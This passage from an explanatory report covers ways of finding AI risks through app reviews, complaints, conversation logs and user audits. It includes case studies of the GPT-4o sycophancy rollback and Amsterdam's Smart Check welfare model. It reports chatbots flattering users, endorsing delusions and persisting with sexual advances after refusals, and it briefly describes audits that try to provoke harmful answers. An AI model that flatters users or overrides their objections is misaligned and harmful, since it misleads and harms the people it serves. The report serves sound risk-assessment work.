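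User reviews and owners' replies are worth reading together, because users know what happened to them and owners are more likely to know why. A user who loses her account may believe that the app banned her because of her race, while the owner may reply that the ban was a mistake. Both could be right if the software makes that mistake more often with some racial groups than with others. A test of the software's error rates for each group could settle this, which the review and reply can't do.

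The causes that owners gave for problems are weak evidence in one respect, because they are excuses that companies made to customers in public. Owners also replied to only about 5 per cent of the flagged reviews, often with a standard apology. They rarely gave a concrete answer about the treatment of users' own content, which was one of the two most common concerns and one that users sometimes blamed on the app's algorithms. Several other concerns, such as the missing dark mode, have little to do with AI.

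### Concerns that ethical frameworks lack

Rezaei Nasab and colleagues decided in advance to look for fairness, whereas Rahman and Chaudhry (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps*, wanted to find concerns that nobody had listed. Rahman and Chaudhry studied 65,948 reviews of five chatbots that offer exercises and conversation based on cognitive behavioural therapy: Wysa, Woebot, Youper, Sintelly and Elomia.

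Software sorted the words in the reviews into 35 topics, each a set of words that tend to occur together. A language model then compared each topic with the principles in existing frameworks, including those of the World Health Organization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). If a topic matched no principle closely enough, the researchers considered it as a possible new concern. They settled on 11, which they call emergent. The last column of the table gives the closest match among the frameworks the researchers summarise.

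| Emergent concern | Share of reviews | Average sentiment | Closest match in a framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usability | 8.9% | +0.35 | Accessibility (EU) |
| Emotional dependency | 8.3% | −0.37 | None |
| Trust | 8.2% | +0.25 | Public trust (UK) |
| Digital fatigue or mental overload | 7.2% | −0.26 | None |
| Social well-being | 7.1% | +0.29 | Societal well-being (EU) |
| User control | 6.8% | +0.18 | Human control (Asilomar AI Principles) |
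| Cultural sensitivity | 5.9% | −0.29 | Cultural diversity (Australia) |
| Algorithmic bias | 5.9% | −0.29 | Avoidance of unfair bias (EU) |
| Explainability | 5.7% | −0.33 | Explainability (OECD) |
| Clinical oversight | 4.8% | −0.16 | Human oversight (EU) |
| Lawfulness | 3.9% | −0.20 | Lawfulness (EU) |

Most of these are therefore less new than the label suggests. Emotional dependency and digital fatigue are the clearest additions. Some reviewers had formed strong attachments to a chatbot, while others found it exhausting because it asked too many questions, repeated itself or misunderstood them. A designer of the housing chatbot could use the complaints about fatigue straight away, since a tenant who tires of questions may give up before she learns her deadline.

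The percentages are less reliable than the concerns themselves. The topic that the researchers linked to emotional dependency consisted of words such as "chat", "bot", "friendly" and "response", which could appear in almost any review of a chatbot. The words for clinical oversight included "personality", "relax" and "supportive". The topic analysis therefore does not show that 8.3 per cent of reviewers were worried about dependency. Estimating how many were would require reading a sample of those reviews.

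### Unwanted sexual advances from Replika

Reviews are most informative when people describe an event in their own words. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied complaints about Replika, Luka's companion chatbot. They collected 154,315 English reviews written between September 2017 and October 2023 from the US Google Play Store. After removing very short and very long reviews, they used software to select the 35,105 with a negative tone.

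GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers read all 1,040 and rejected 240 (23 per cent), leaving 800. The true number is probably higher, because the filters removed longer complaints and those in reviews that the software judged positive overall.

| What reviewers described | Share of the 800 reviews |
| --- | --- |
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 22.1% |
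| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's own photos | 13.2% |
| Sexual approaches followed by an offer of a paid subscription | 11.6% |
| Safety features that failed to stop the behaviour | 10.6% |
| Sexual conversation very soon after the user began | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to tell | 39.6% |

A review could count in more than one row. Some users had said no several times, voted down the messages or told the chatbot to stop. One had set the chatbot to act as a brother "so it wouldn't hit on me", but it hit on them anyway. In 21 of the reviews, users said they were minors.

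These accounts describe causes of harm that a test of the chatbot's replies could easily miss. Several users received a blurred sexual picture and then an invitation to pay to see it. That harm came from the chatbot, the picture feature and the sales screen working together. The reports of votes and settings that didn't work are just as useful to other developers, who can check whether a user's "stop" changes anything in their own product.

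Users had complained of harassment since the app's release in 2017, though the complaints were always a small share of the reviews. That share rose around September 2022, when the company let the chatbot's avatars send selfies, and peaked at 2.97 per cent in December, shortly before the news media covered the story. It fell after Italy's data protection authority barred the company from using Italians' personal data and the company restricted sexual features. The timing does not prove that the selfies caused the rise. Anyone who had read the reviews, including a competitor planning a similar product, could have identified the risk years before it made the news.

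### Star ratings and complaint channels

An average rating would have hidden the problem, because even in the worst month about 97 per cent of Replika's reviews were about something else. Averages also depend on who does the rating. Rahman and Chaudhry report that Woebot scores 3.5 out of 5 in Google's store and 4.6 in Apple's, and that Youper scores 3.9 and 4.8.

Ratings are better for deciding which reviews to read. A sudden fall after an update gives a team a date and a version to investigate, and it makes sense to start with the one-star reviews. The team should also read some five-star reviews. Tjikhoeri and colleagues counted a review as evidence of harm if it described something clearly harmful, even if the reviewer approved of it. Their example is a user who loves an app so much that they are "using it 24/7".

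A complaint made directly to an organisation can be easier to investigate than a public review. If a tenant complains about a council's chatbot and gives her name and the date, the council can find her conversation, the leaflet the chatbot used and the decision on her benefit claim. A complaints channel can also accept reports from people who never use the chatbot, such as her landlord. If the complaint form offers only "wrong information", "slow" and "rude", a complaint about a wrong opening hour will fall into the same category as one about a lost month of benefit. The council could add a box where people can describe what happened as a result.

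Organisations can also receive the information but fail to pass it on. Complaints staff usually aim to resolve each case, so they may apologise to 12 tenants about the same deadline without telling anyone who could replace the leaflet. One remedy is to send a copy of each complaint about the chatbot to whoever keeps the risk register. Caseworkers should be able to report problems the same way, because many tenants will tell them about a wrong answer without making a formal complaint.

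### Conversations that users rated too highly

A company that runs a chatbot can also examine users' conversations, including those of users who never complain. Anthropic did this for *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values.

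The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The models also summarised groups of similar conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. In others, it confidently judged a user's partner based only on the user's account, or wrote complete romantic messages for the user to send.

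Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases appeared in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

Conversation logs usually end before any consequences appear, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of regretted actions in 0.018 per cent. After sending a message Claude had drafted, some users wrote "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

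Sharma and colleagues then examined more than half a million conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than rated conversations overall.

When conversations showed signs that harm had already happened, the ratings depended on whether the user had noticed. People can't object to a false belief while they still hold it, and conversations in which someone had adopted one were still rated above average. Conversations in which someone had acted against their values, or accepted a judgement that was not their own, were rated well below average, probably because the signs of these harms often included regret.

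The study shows that a team can't use high ratings as evidence that a conversation was safe. It doesn't show that the worrying answers caused the high ratings, because the ratings apply to whole conversations, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and people who choose to give ratings may differ from those who don't. Mistaking high ratings for evidence of safety is a bigger problem if a company also trains its model on user ratings, as OpenAI did for an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

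Trends in feedback are also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The model or its users may have changed, or fewer people may have given feedback about basic failures as models improved, making the worrying conversations a larger share of those rated.

The council could search the housing chatbot's logs for signs of trouble that tenants would not think to report, such as a tenant asking the same question four times, leaving in the middle of a form, or mentioning an eviction notice and getting no telephone number. The council would first have to tell tenants that it does this and limit who can read the messages. As in an A/B test, it would also need its claims records to learn who claimed late.

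### Audits by users

An organisation can also ask users to look for faults. In 2021, Twitter offered a bounty to members of the public who found bias in its image-cropping algorithm. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a more structured system, in which users try out an image generator, consider whether its pictures are harmful, report what they find, and discuss and verify one another's reports. In a trial lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures, and AI practitioners thought they could act on the reports.

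In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when auditors get help from AI. Their 71 participants tried to make an AI shopping assistant produce harmful answers, such as bad advice about a purchase. Each participant worked both with and without an AI tool that suggested things to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted a report.

With the tool, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and individual auditors explored a wider range of attacks. But the tool's suggestions also influenced, and sometimes narrowed, what they tried next. Auditors often accepted the tool's assessments and draft reports with few changes. This undermines a main reason for asking users, which is that they can judge harm in ways a model can't. Auditors could write down their own judgement before they see the tool's, as Siddique recommends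 for hazard analysis.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who might use such reports. The practitioners wanted to know which areas the auditors had covered, as well as what had failed. They also wanted enough detail to repeat a successful attack after a fix, and some evidence that the auditing tool was reliable. App store reviews offer almost none of this, because reviewers rarely record what they typed. Audits are therefore a useful way to follow up reviews. If several reviewers write that a chatbot ignores the word "stop", an organisation can ask 20 users to try it and keep the full conversations.

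In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that many audits, including some by users, overlook harms in products that adapt to each person. Two people from the same group may react differently to the same answer, and one person's reaction may change over time. Someone might welcome suggestions of food from her culture and, months later, find them stereotyped. An audit that lasts an afternoon would record only the first reaction.

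Cha also objects that reporting harm takes work and can require people to reveal private things about themselves. This burden falls most heavily on members of minority groups, who may not benefit from the repairs. The paper argues this without running a trial, so it cannot show how many people stay silent for these reasons. The council could reduce the burden cheaply by paying tenants who take part in an audit, letting them report a fault without explaining their circumstances, and contacting them again after a few months.

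### Silent users, missing languages and fake reviews

Most users never write a review. Wysa, for example, has about 151,000 reviews in Google's store from almost 4.5 million downloads, or roughly three for every 100, and nobody knows how the other 97 would have described the app. Three reviews about late claims might therefore mean that three tenants lost money or that 100 did, and an absence of reviews doesn't mean nobody was harmed. People who are affected without using the product, such as a tenant's children, will not appear in its reviews.

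Another gap is language, since the fairness, Replika and mental health studies used only reviews in English. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues identified language discrimination as a major concern after discarding reviews in other languages, so the complaints about missing Urdu and Arabic came from people who could complain in English. People who couldn't were probably worse off, and might have described problems that the English speakers didn't have. A council with many Polish-speaking tenants should read the Polish complaints even if there are too few to train a classifier.

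The studies also cover app stores unevenly. The fairness study used only Android apps, and all the Replika reviews came from Google's store. Rahman and Chaudhry included Apple's store, but its public feed offers only recent reviews, so 3,087 of their 65,948 reviews came from there. The Woebot and Youper ratings suggest that users of the two stores can have quite different opinions of the same app.

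Reviews can also be fake. Sorathiya and Ginde cite an earlier survey that identified spam and fake reviews as a major difficulty for this kind of research. A company may buy praise for its own app or complaints about a competitor's. Google requires people to install an app before they review it, but paid reviewers can do that too. Warning signs include many reviews on one day and the same phrases under different names. Fake reviews do more harm to counts than to the search for new risks, because a team can try to reproduce a complaint before acting on it. The main harm to that search is that teams spend time on false complaints and miss real ones buried under paid praise.

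Evidence about one product may not apply to another, or even to a later version of the same product. Replika changed its language model several times between 2020 and 2021 and added the selfies in 2022, so a review from 2019 described quite a different system. The council's chatbot will not send pictures or sell subscriptions, so complaints about those are not relevant. But it will have a button for reporting bad answers, and Replika's users repeatedly reported bad answers without effect. Before release, someone at the council should press that button and check who receives the report.

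## Two cases in which the methods disagreed

Organisations that use several methods sometimes get conflicting answers. In April 2025, OpenAI had good test results and favourable user ratings for a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but some of its testers thought the model was behaving oddly. Amsterdam had a different conflict over Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city's experts and bias tests supported the project, but a council representing welfare recipients wanted it stopped. Both organisations went ahead and later changed their minds.

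### The review of the GPT-4o update

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the chatbot praised almost any idea and supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

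OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, whereas the people ChatGPT flattered were usually asking for ordinary help or advice.

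Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly name sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which is based on a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did call the new version sycophantic, and managers approved it anyway because of its effect on engagement. The difference matters because a team can quickly write a test for a named problem such as flattery, but not for a feeling that something is wrong.

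In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version. They preferred its answers and were more likely to return every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' reprint of the New York Times article.

An earlier sign came in March, when users began emailing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other executives about extraordinary exchanges with ChatGPT. The writers felt that it understood them better than any human being had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint. They were delighted, so a search for complaints would probably have missed them.

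| Source of evidence | What OpenAI learned | What it did not learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails in March | Some users were having conversations that they found extraordinary | How many other users were having them |
| Offline evaluations | The model did well on the qualities tested | How often it flattered people |
| Safety tests | Mainly how it responded to malicious users | How it affected people who trusted it |
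| Expert testers | Something about its behaviour felt wrong | How common or serious the problem was |
| A/B test | Users liked the new version | Whether its answers were good for them |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on what the testers had said, and it chose to release it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, so the rollback was only a partial remedy.

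### User approval in training and testing

User approval was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had also used it to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

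Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to put all her savings into a doubtful business. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If training uses only the main signal, it favours the candid answer. If the approval signal makes up 40 per cent of the score, the result changes:

candid answer = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

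flattering answer = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training now favours flattery, although nobody intended it to. The A/B test couldn't expose the problem because, like the training, it counted thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to earn them will tend to do well. The test also recorded which answers users preferred and how much they used ChatGPT, but a flattering model may score well on those measures too, because some users enjoy praise.

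*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a prompt and rates the answer. Someone with no stake in the doubtful business would have less reason to enjoy hearing it called brilliant. OpenAI could therefore have asked other people to judge a sample of the answers.

The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI initially thought that the changes may have caused the problem together, and it found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. A team that tests each change separately therefore still has to test the finished product for the same faults.

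### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and would sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI did add the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5, although its A/B test in April had not revealed the problem. Sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users than with GPT-4o.

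However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. This creates a similar difficulty, since a model can learn to avoid what the scorer recognises as flattery while still flattering in other ways. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz warns that such training could make sycophancy harder to notice and so more dangerous, though he considers the subtler kind a large improvement in the short term. He also writes that GPT-5's sycophancy "still isn't great". OpenAI's figures are good evidence that obvious flattery fell, but weaker evidence about the subtle kind.

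Work on emotional reliance took longer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for it, created for an October 2025 update. According to OpenAI, more than 170 mental health experts helped with that update, which cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent.

OpenAI also kept its promise about small updates at least once. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's announcement of a slightly warmer GPT-5, which included the result of a sycophancy test.

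The promise to block launches on qualitative grounds is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but that model had done badly on alignment tests, so the case doesn't show whether managers would now stop a model that passed its tests but worried the people who had talked to it.

### Amsterdam's plan for a fair algorithm

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

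The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose applications for investigation more accurately. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of incorrect applications, partly because people who receive too much money have to pay it back. In one document, it predicted that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

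In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of Smart Check. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the statistics. The journalists obtained the model through a public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group.

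Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its designers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each piece affects the score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, from which it could also learn the mistakes of past investigators.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council did not. This body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022, it advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, lists three objections:

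- The model used characteristics such as year of birth, which the council considered discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and some other characteristics. They took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, but continued with the project. The council stopped working with them.

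### Bias tests and a correction

In May 2022, the city tested the first model on recent applications. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

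These figures depend on what counts as fair. Lighthouse Reports compares four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

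Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the measure in the table's second row, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

In general, a model cannot satisfy every measure when some groups have more incorrect applications than others. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 applicants, with 100 incorrect applications in the first and 200 in the second. If a model catches 80 per cent of the incorrect applications in each group and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the correct ones, 90 of its 170 flags in the first group are wrong (53 per cent), compared with 80 of 240 in the second (33 per cent). Correct applications are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but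 a flag is much less reliable in the first.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. They did the opposite for cases that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

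The correction also widened the difference between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong, and increased the disadvantage for full-time parents. The city's bias analysis did not cover parenthood, so its developers would not have noticed the effect on parents.

They had also examined the caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Before the pilot, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, described Smart Check as fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic and better than staff at choosing applications. In internal tests, accuracy had improved by 20 per cent.

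### What happened in the live pilot

When the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often.

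Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and did little to improve how well incorrect applications were found. The training data help to explain the extra flags, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have reduced the flags by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

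The city's own evaluation was more positive. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and wrongly flag fewer people, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers independently assessed the same applications. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each one alongside the model, while Lighthouse says that the model replaced the caseworkers' selection, which left the city with no direct comparison. If Lighthouse is right, both sides were comparing the pilot with results from another period, and neither had very strong evidence for its conclusion about performance.

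In a pilot of this size, the difference could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. At a rate 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 160 men, the same relative difference would occur only about one time in 30. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

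Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, decided against it and announced the end of the pilot in November 2023. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended the same decision earlier in November. He argued that the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it.

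| Source of evidence | What the city learned | What it did not learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert reviews | The data protection bodies and Deloitte approved | Whether the model would treat real applicants fairly |
| Participation Council | Representatives of welfare recipients opposed the project in principle | Which groups the model would wrongly flag |
| Bias tests | The first model was biased by nationality and sex | How the correction affected parents |
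| Live pilot | The earlier results did not hold for new applicants | How much of the new bias was due to chance |

### Which objections could measurement settle?

The testers' unease about GPT-4o raised a largely factual question that OpenAI could have tested. The company published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 little more than three months after the rollback, and a rough test would have taken much less time. Before the launch, staff could have given the old and new models 200 bad plans and counted how often each model praised them. They would still have needed to decide how much flattery was acceptable, but a large increase would have given them numerical evidence for the testers' concern to consider alongside the A/B results.

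Measurement could settle only part of the Participation Council's case. The developers could test whether age or another characteristic made the model less fair, once they had chosen a definition of fairness. A longer pilot could have shown whether the bias against women was real.

Testing could not settle the objection about proportionality. The council cited a figure of about 3 per cent for fraudulent applications, or 30 in every 1,000. The city's model looked for mistakes as well as fraud, so it had more than those 30 to find, but it still had to process the data of all 1,000 applicants. A test can show how many bad applications the model finds and how many honest people it sends to an investigator, but it can't determine how many honest people the city may fairly investigate to find one bad application. No accuracy figure could answer the objection about democratic control either, because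 that objection would have applied even to a perfect model.

The pilot therefore supported only some of the council's objections. Its members had feared discrimination, and Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, was not surprised by the result. But she also said the existing system discriminated, and the council had already wanted the city to stop before anyone knew how the model would perform. Most of the council's objections would have remained even if the pilot had gone well.

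### The case against stopping for vague unease

A company that held back every model its testers disliked might release very little. Lambert writes that strange models are common in AI development and that testers can struggle to identify what is wrong with them. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to consider, most of them apparently good. The testers seem right in hindsight, but to know how well their unease predicts problems, OpenAI would also have to count the times that testers worried about a model that turned out to be fine.

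Delaying or abandoning a system has drawbacks too. The GPT-4o update was also meant to improve ChatGPT's memory and give it more recent information, and a delay would have made users wait longer for both. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found this part of the decision difficult. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported the project, and thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system.

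These are good arguments against giving every worried person a permanent veto, but the council should still find out what worries people before overruling them. A short delay is often enough. Suppose a caseworker thinks the housing chatbot sounds too reassuring. The council could give her two days to find examples. If she finds the chatbot telling tenants that their claims should be fine when it cannot know this, the team can write 100 questions that ineligible tenants might ask and count how often the chatbot falsely reassures them. If she finds nothing, the council can release the chatbot in one district and keep checking for the problem. OpenAI had an even stronger reason to spend a few days on such a test because it had hundreds of millions of users.

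The Participation Council objected to scoring welfare applicants, and more testing would not have resolved that objection. Whether to score applicants was a political choice, and the city could have put it to its elected council in 2021, before it had a working model. Instead, elected members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, one of those members, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

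They finally discussed the project in detail in early 2024, and on 17 April they agreed to end it. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city had also abolished the Participation Council that January. According to the decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly, and the city would consult organisations representing welfare recipients while it prepared a new one.

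## Recording the findings, estimating what was missed, and what the rules require

OpenAI's testers thought something was off about the GPT-4o update, and Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check, but managers went ahead both times. A risk register can give concerns like these a written entry and an owner, so that whoever approves a release has to record why they went ahead despite the concern, although it can't force managers to stop.

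The register also brings together findings in very different forms, such as a test score and a one-star review. If the engineers and the complaints team keep separate lists, neither may notice that they have found the same fault.

### What an entry contains

An entry should trace the risk from its source to the harm. It should also record who found the risk and how, what the evidence is, who has to act, and what would make the team look at it again. Here are two entries the council might write for the housing-benefit chatbot.

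| | Entry 7: last year's deadline | Entry 19: loss of the advice line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk source | Nobody has the job of replacing old leaflets | Managers expect the chatbot to reduce the cost of telephone staff |
| Event | The chatbot gives a tenant the old date, and she applies three weeks late | Calls fall, and the council cuts the line's opening hours |
| Harm | She loses three weeks of benefit and falls behind with her rent | Tenants who cannot type lose their only source of help |
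| How the council found it | Hazard analysis, then an offline evaluation, then a complaint about the old search page | A charity raised it in a workshop |
| Evidence | 9 of 500 test answers gave the old date | No measurement, because the effect could take a year or more to appear |
| Severity | High | High |
| Owner | Head of the benefits policy team | Councillor responsible for housing |
| Action | Give a web editor the job of replacing leaflets, then repeat the test | Publish a decision on the line's future before release |
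| When to look again | A rule, a leaflet or the model changes | Calls fall by a fifth in any three months |

Severity has a row of its own because multiplying it by other scores, as in a Risk Priority Number, can hide a catastrophe.

Entry 19 has no test result and may never have one. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI framework, advises organisations to document the risks they will not measure and to justify leaving them unmeasured. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes it a high priority to keep tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet. Otherwise a team will tend to work on the entries that have numbers. A tester's vague unease can also go into the register as it stands, with a named person assigned to look for examples.

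In a large organisation, senior managers see only a summary of many risk registers. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST opened for comment until 7 December, explains how to build that summary from technology teams' registers. The draft covers information technology in general, including AI. Its aim, according to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), is to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks.

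In purely financial terms, entry 7 for the housing chatbot could look like a saving, because the benefits budget pays out less when a tenant claims three weeks late. The council should therefore keep the row on harm in the version that councillors read.

### Merging duplicates

An engineer's report of an outdated document, a caseworker's worry about missed deadlines and a tenant's complaint about losing three weeks' money may all belong under entry 7. The team should merge them but keep the original wording of each, because the complaint describes the harm and the engineer's report describes the cause.

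Two findings that share a harm may need different repairs, so a practical rule is to merge them only if the same repair would prevent both, and otherwise to link them. The tenant who counted her month from the day she opened the envelope also lost benefit, but the chatbot had given her the right date. If the team put her case under entry 7, it would close the entry once the editor replaced the leaflets, and other tenants would go on misreading the answer.

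Merging can also erase a disagreement. If caseworkers rate a risk as severe and the contractor rates it as minor, an average matches neither view. The entry should show both ratings and the reasons for them.

### Turning complaints into tests, and test failures into questions

A complaint describes one event, so staff need to turn it into a statement that testers can check. Suppose a tenant writes that the council's website gave her until the end of the month, but the benefits office then told her she was late. Staff find the page she saw and confirm that it showed last year's date. They write down that the chatbot should give the current deadline for her kind of claim, then ask it her question in 30 different wordings. If the chatbot fails, the team fixes the fault and repeats the test after every later change. If it passes, the complaint should stay open for a while, because she may have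 misunderstood a correct page, and only a trial with users would reveal that.

Test failures can raise questions that engineers can't answer. Suppose the testers send the chatbot 50 messages that mention an eviction notice, and it passes 44 of them to the advice line. The failure rate is 12 per cent, but the team doesn't know what a tenant would do after getting one of the other six answers. It can show one of those answers to tenants and advisers and ask them what would happen next. An adviser might explain how few days a tenant has to answer court papers, which would raise the severity. A tenant might say that she wouldn't phone the line anyway, because she thinks the council would tell her landlord. The team would record that as a separate risk, which more testing of the transfers would not have found.

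### Estimating how many risks are missing

The register lists only the risks that somebody found, but we can use its entries to estimate roughly how many risks were missed, with a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose they catch 30 fish in a pond, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 20 fish, and 12 of those have tags. Since 60 per cent of the second catch is tagged, the 30 tagged fish are probably about 60 per cent of all the fish in the pond, so the pond has about 50 fish.

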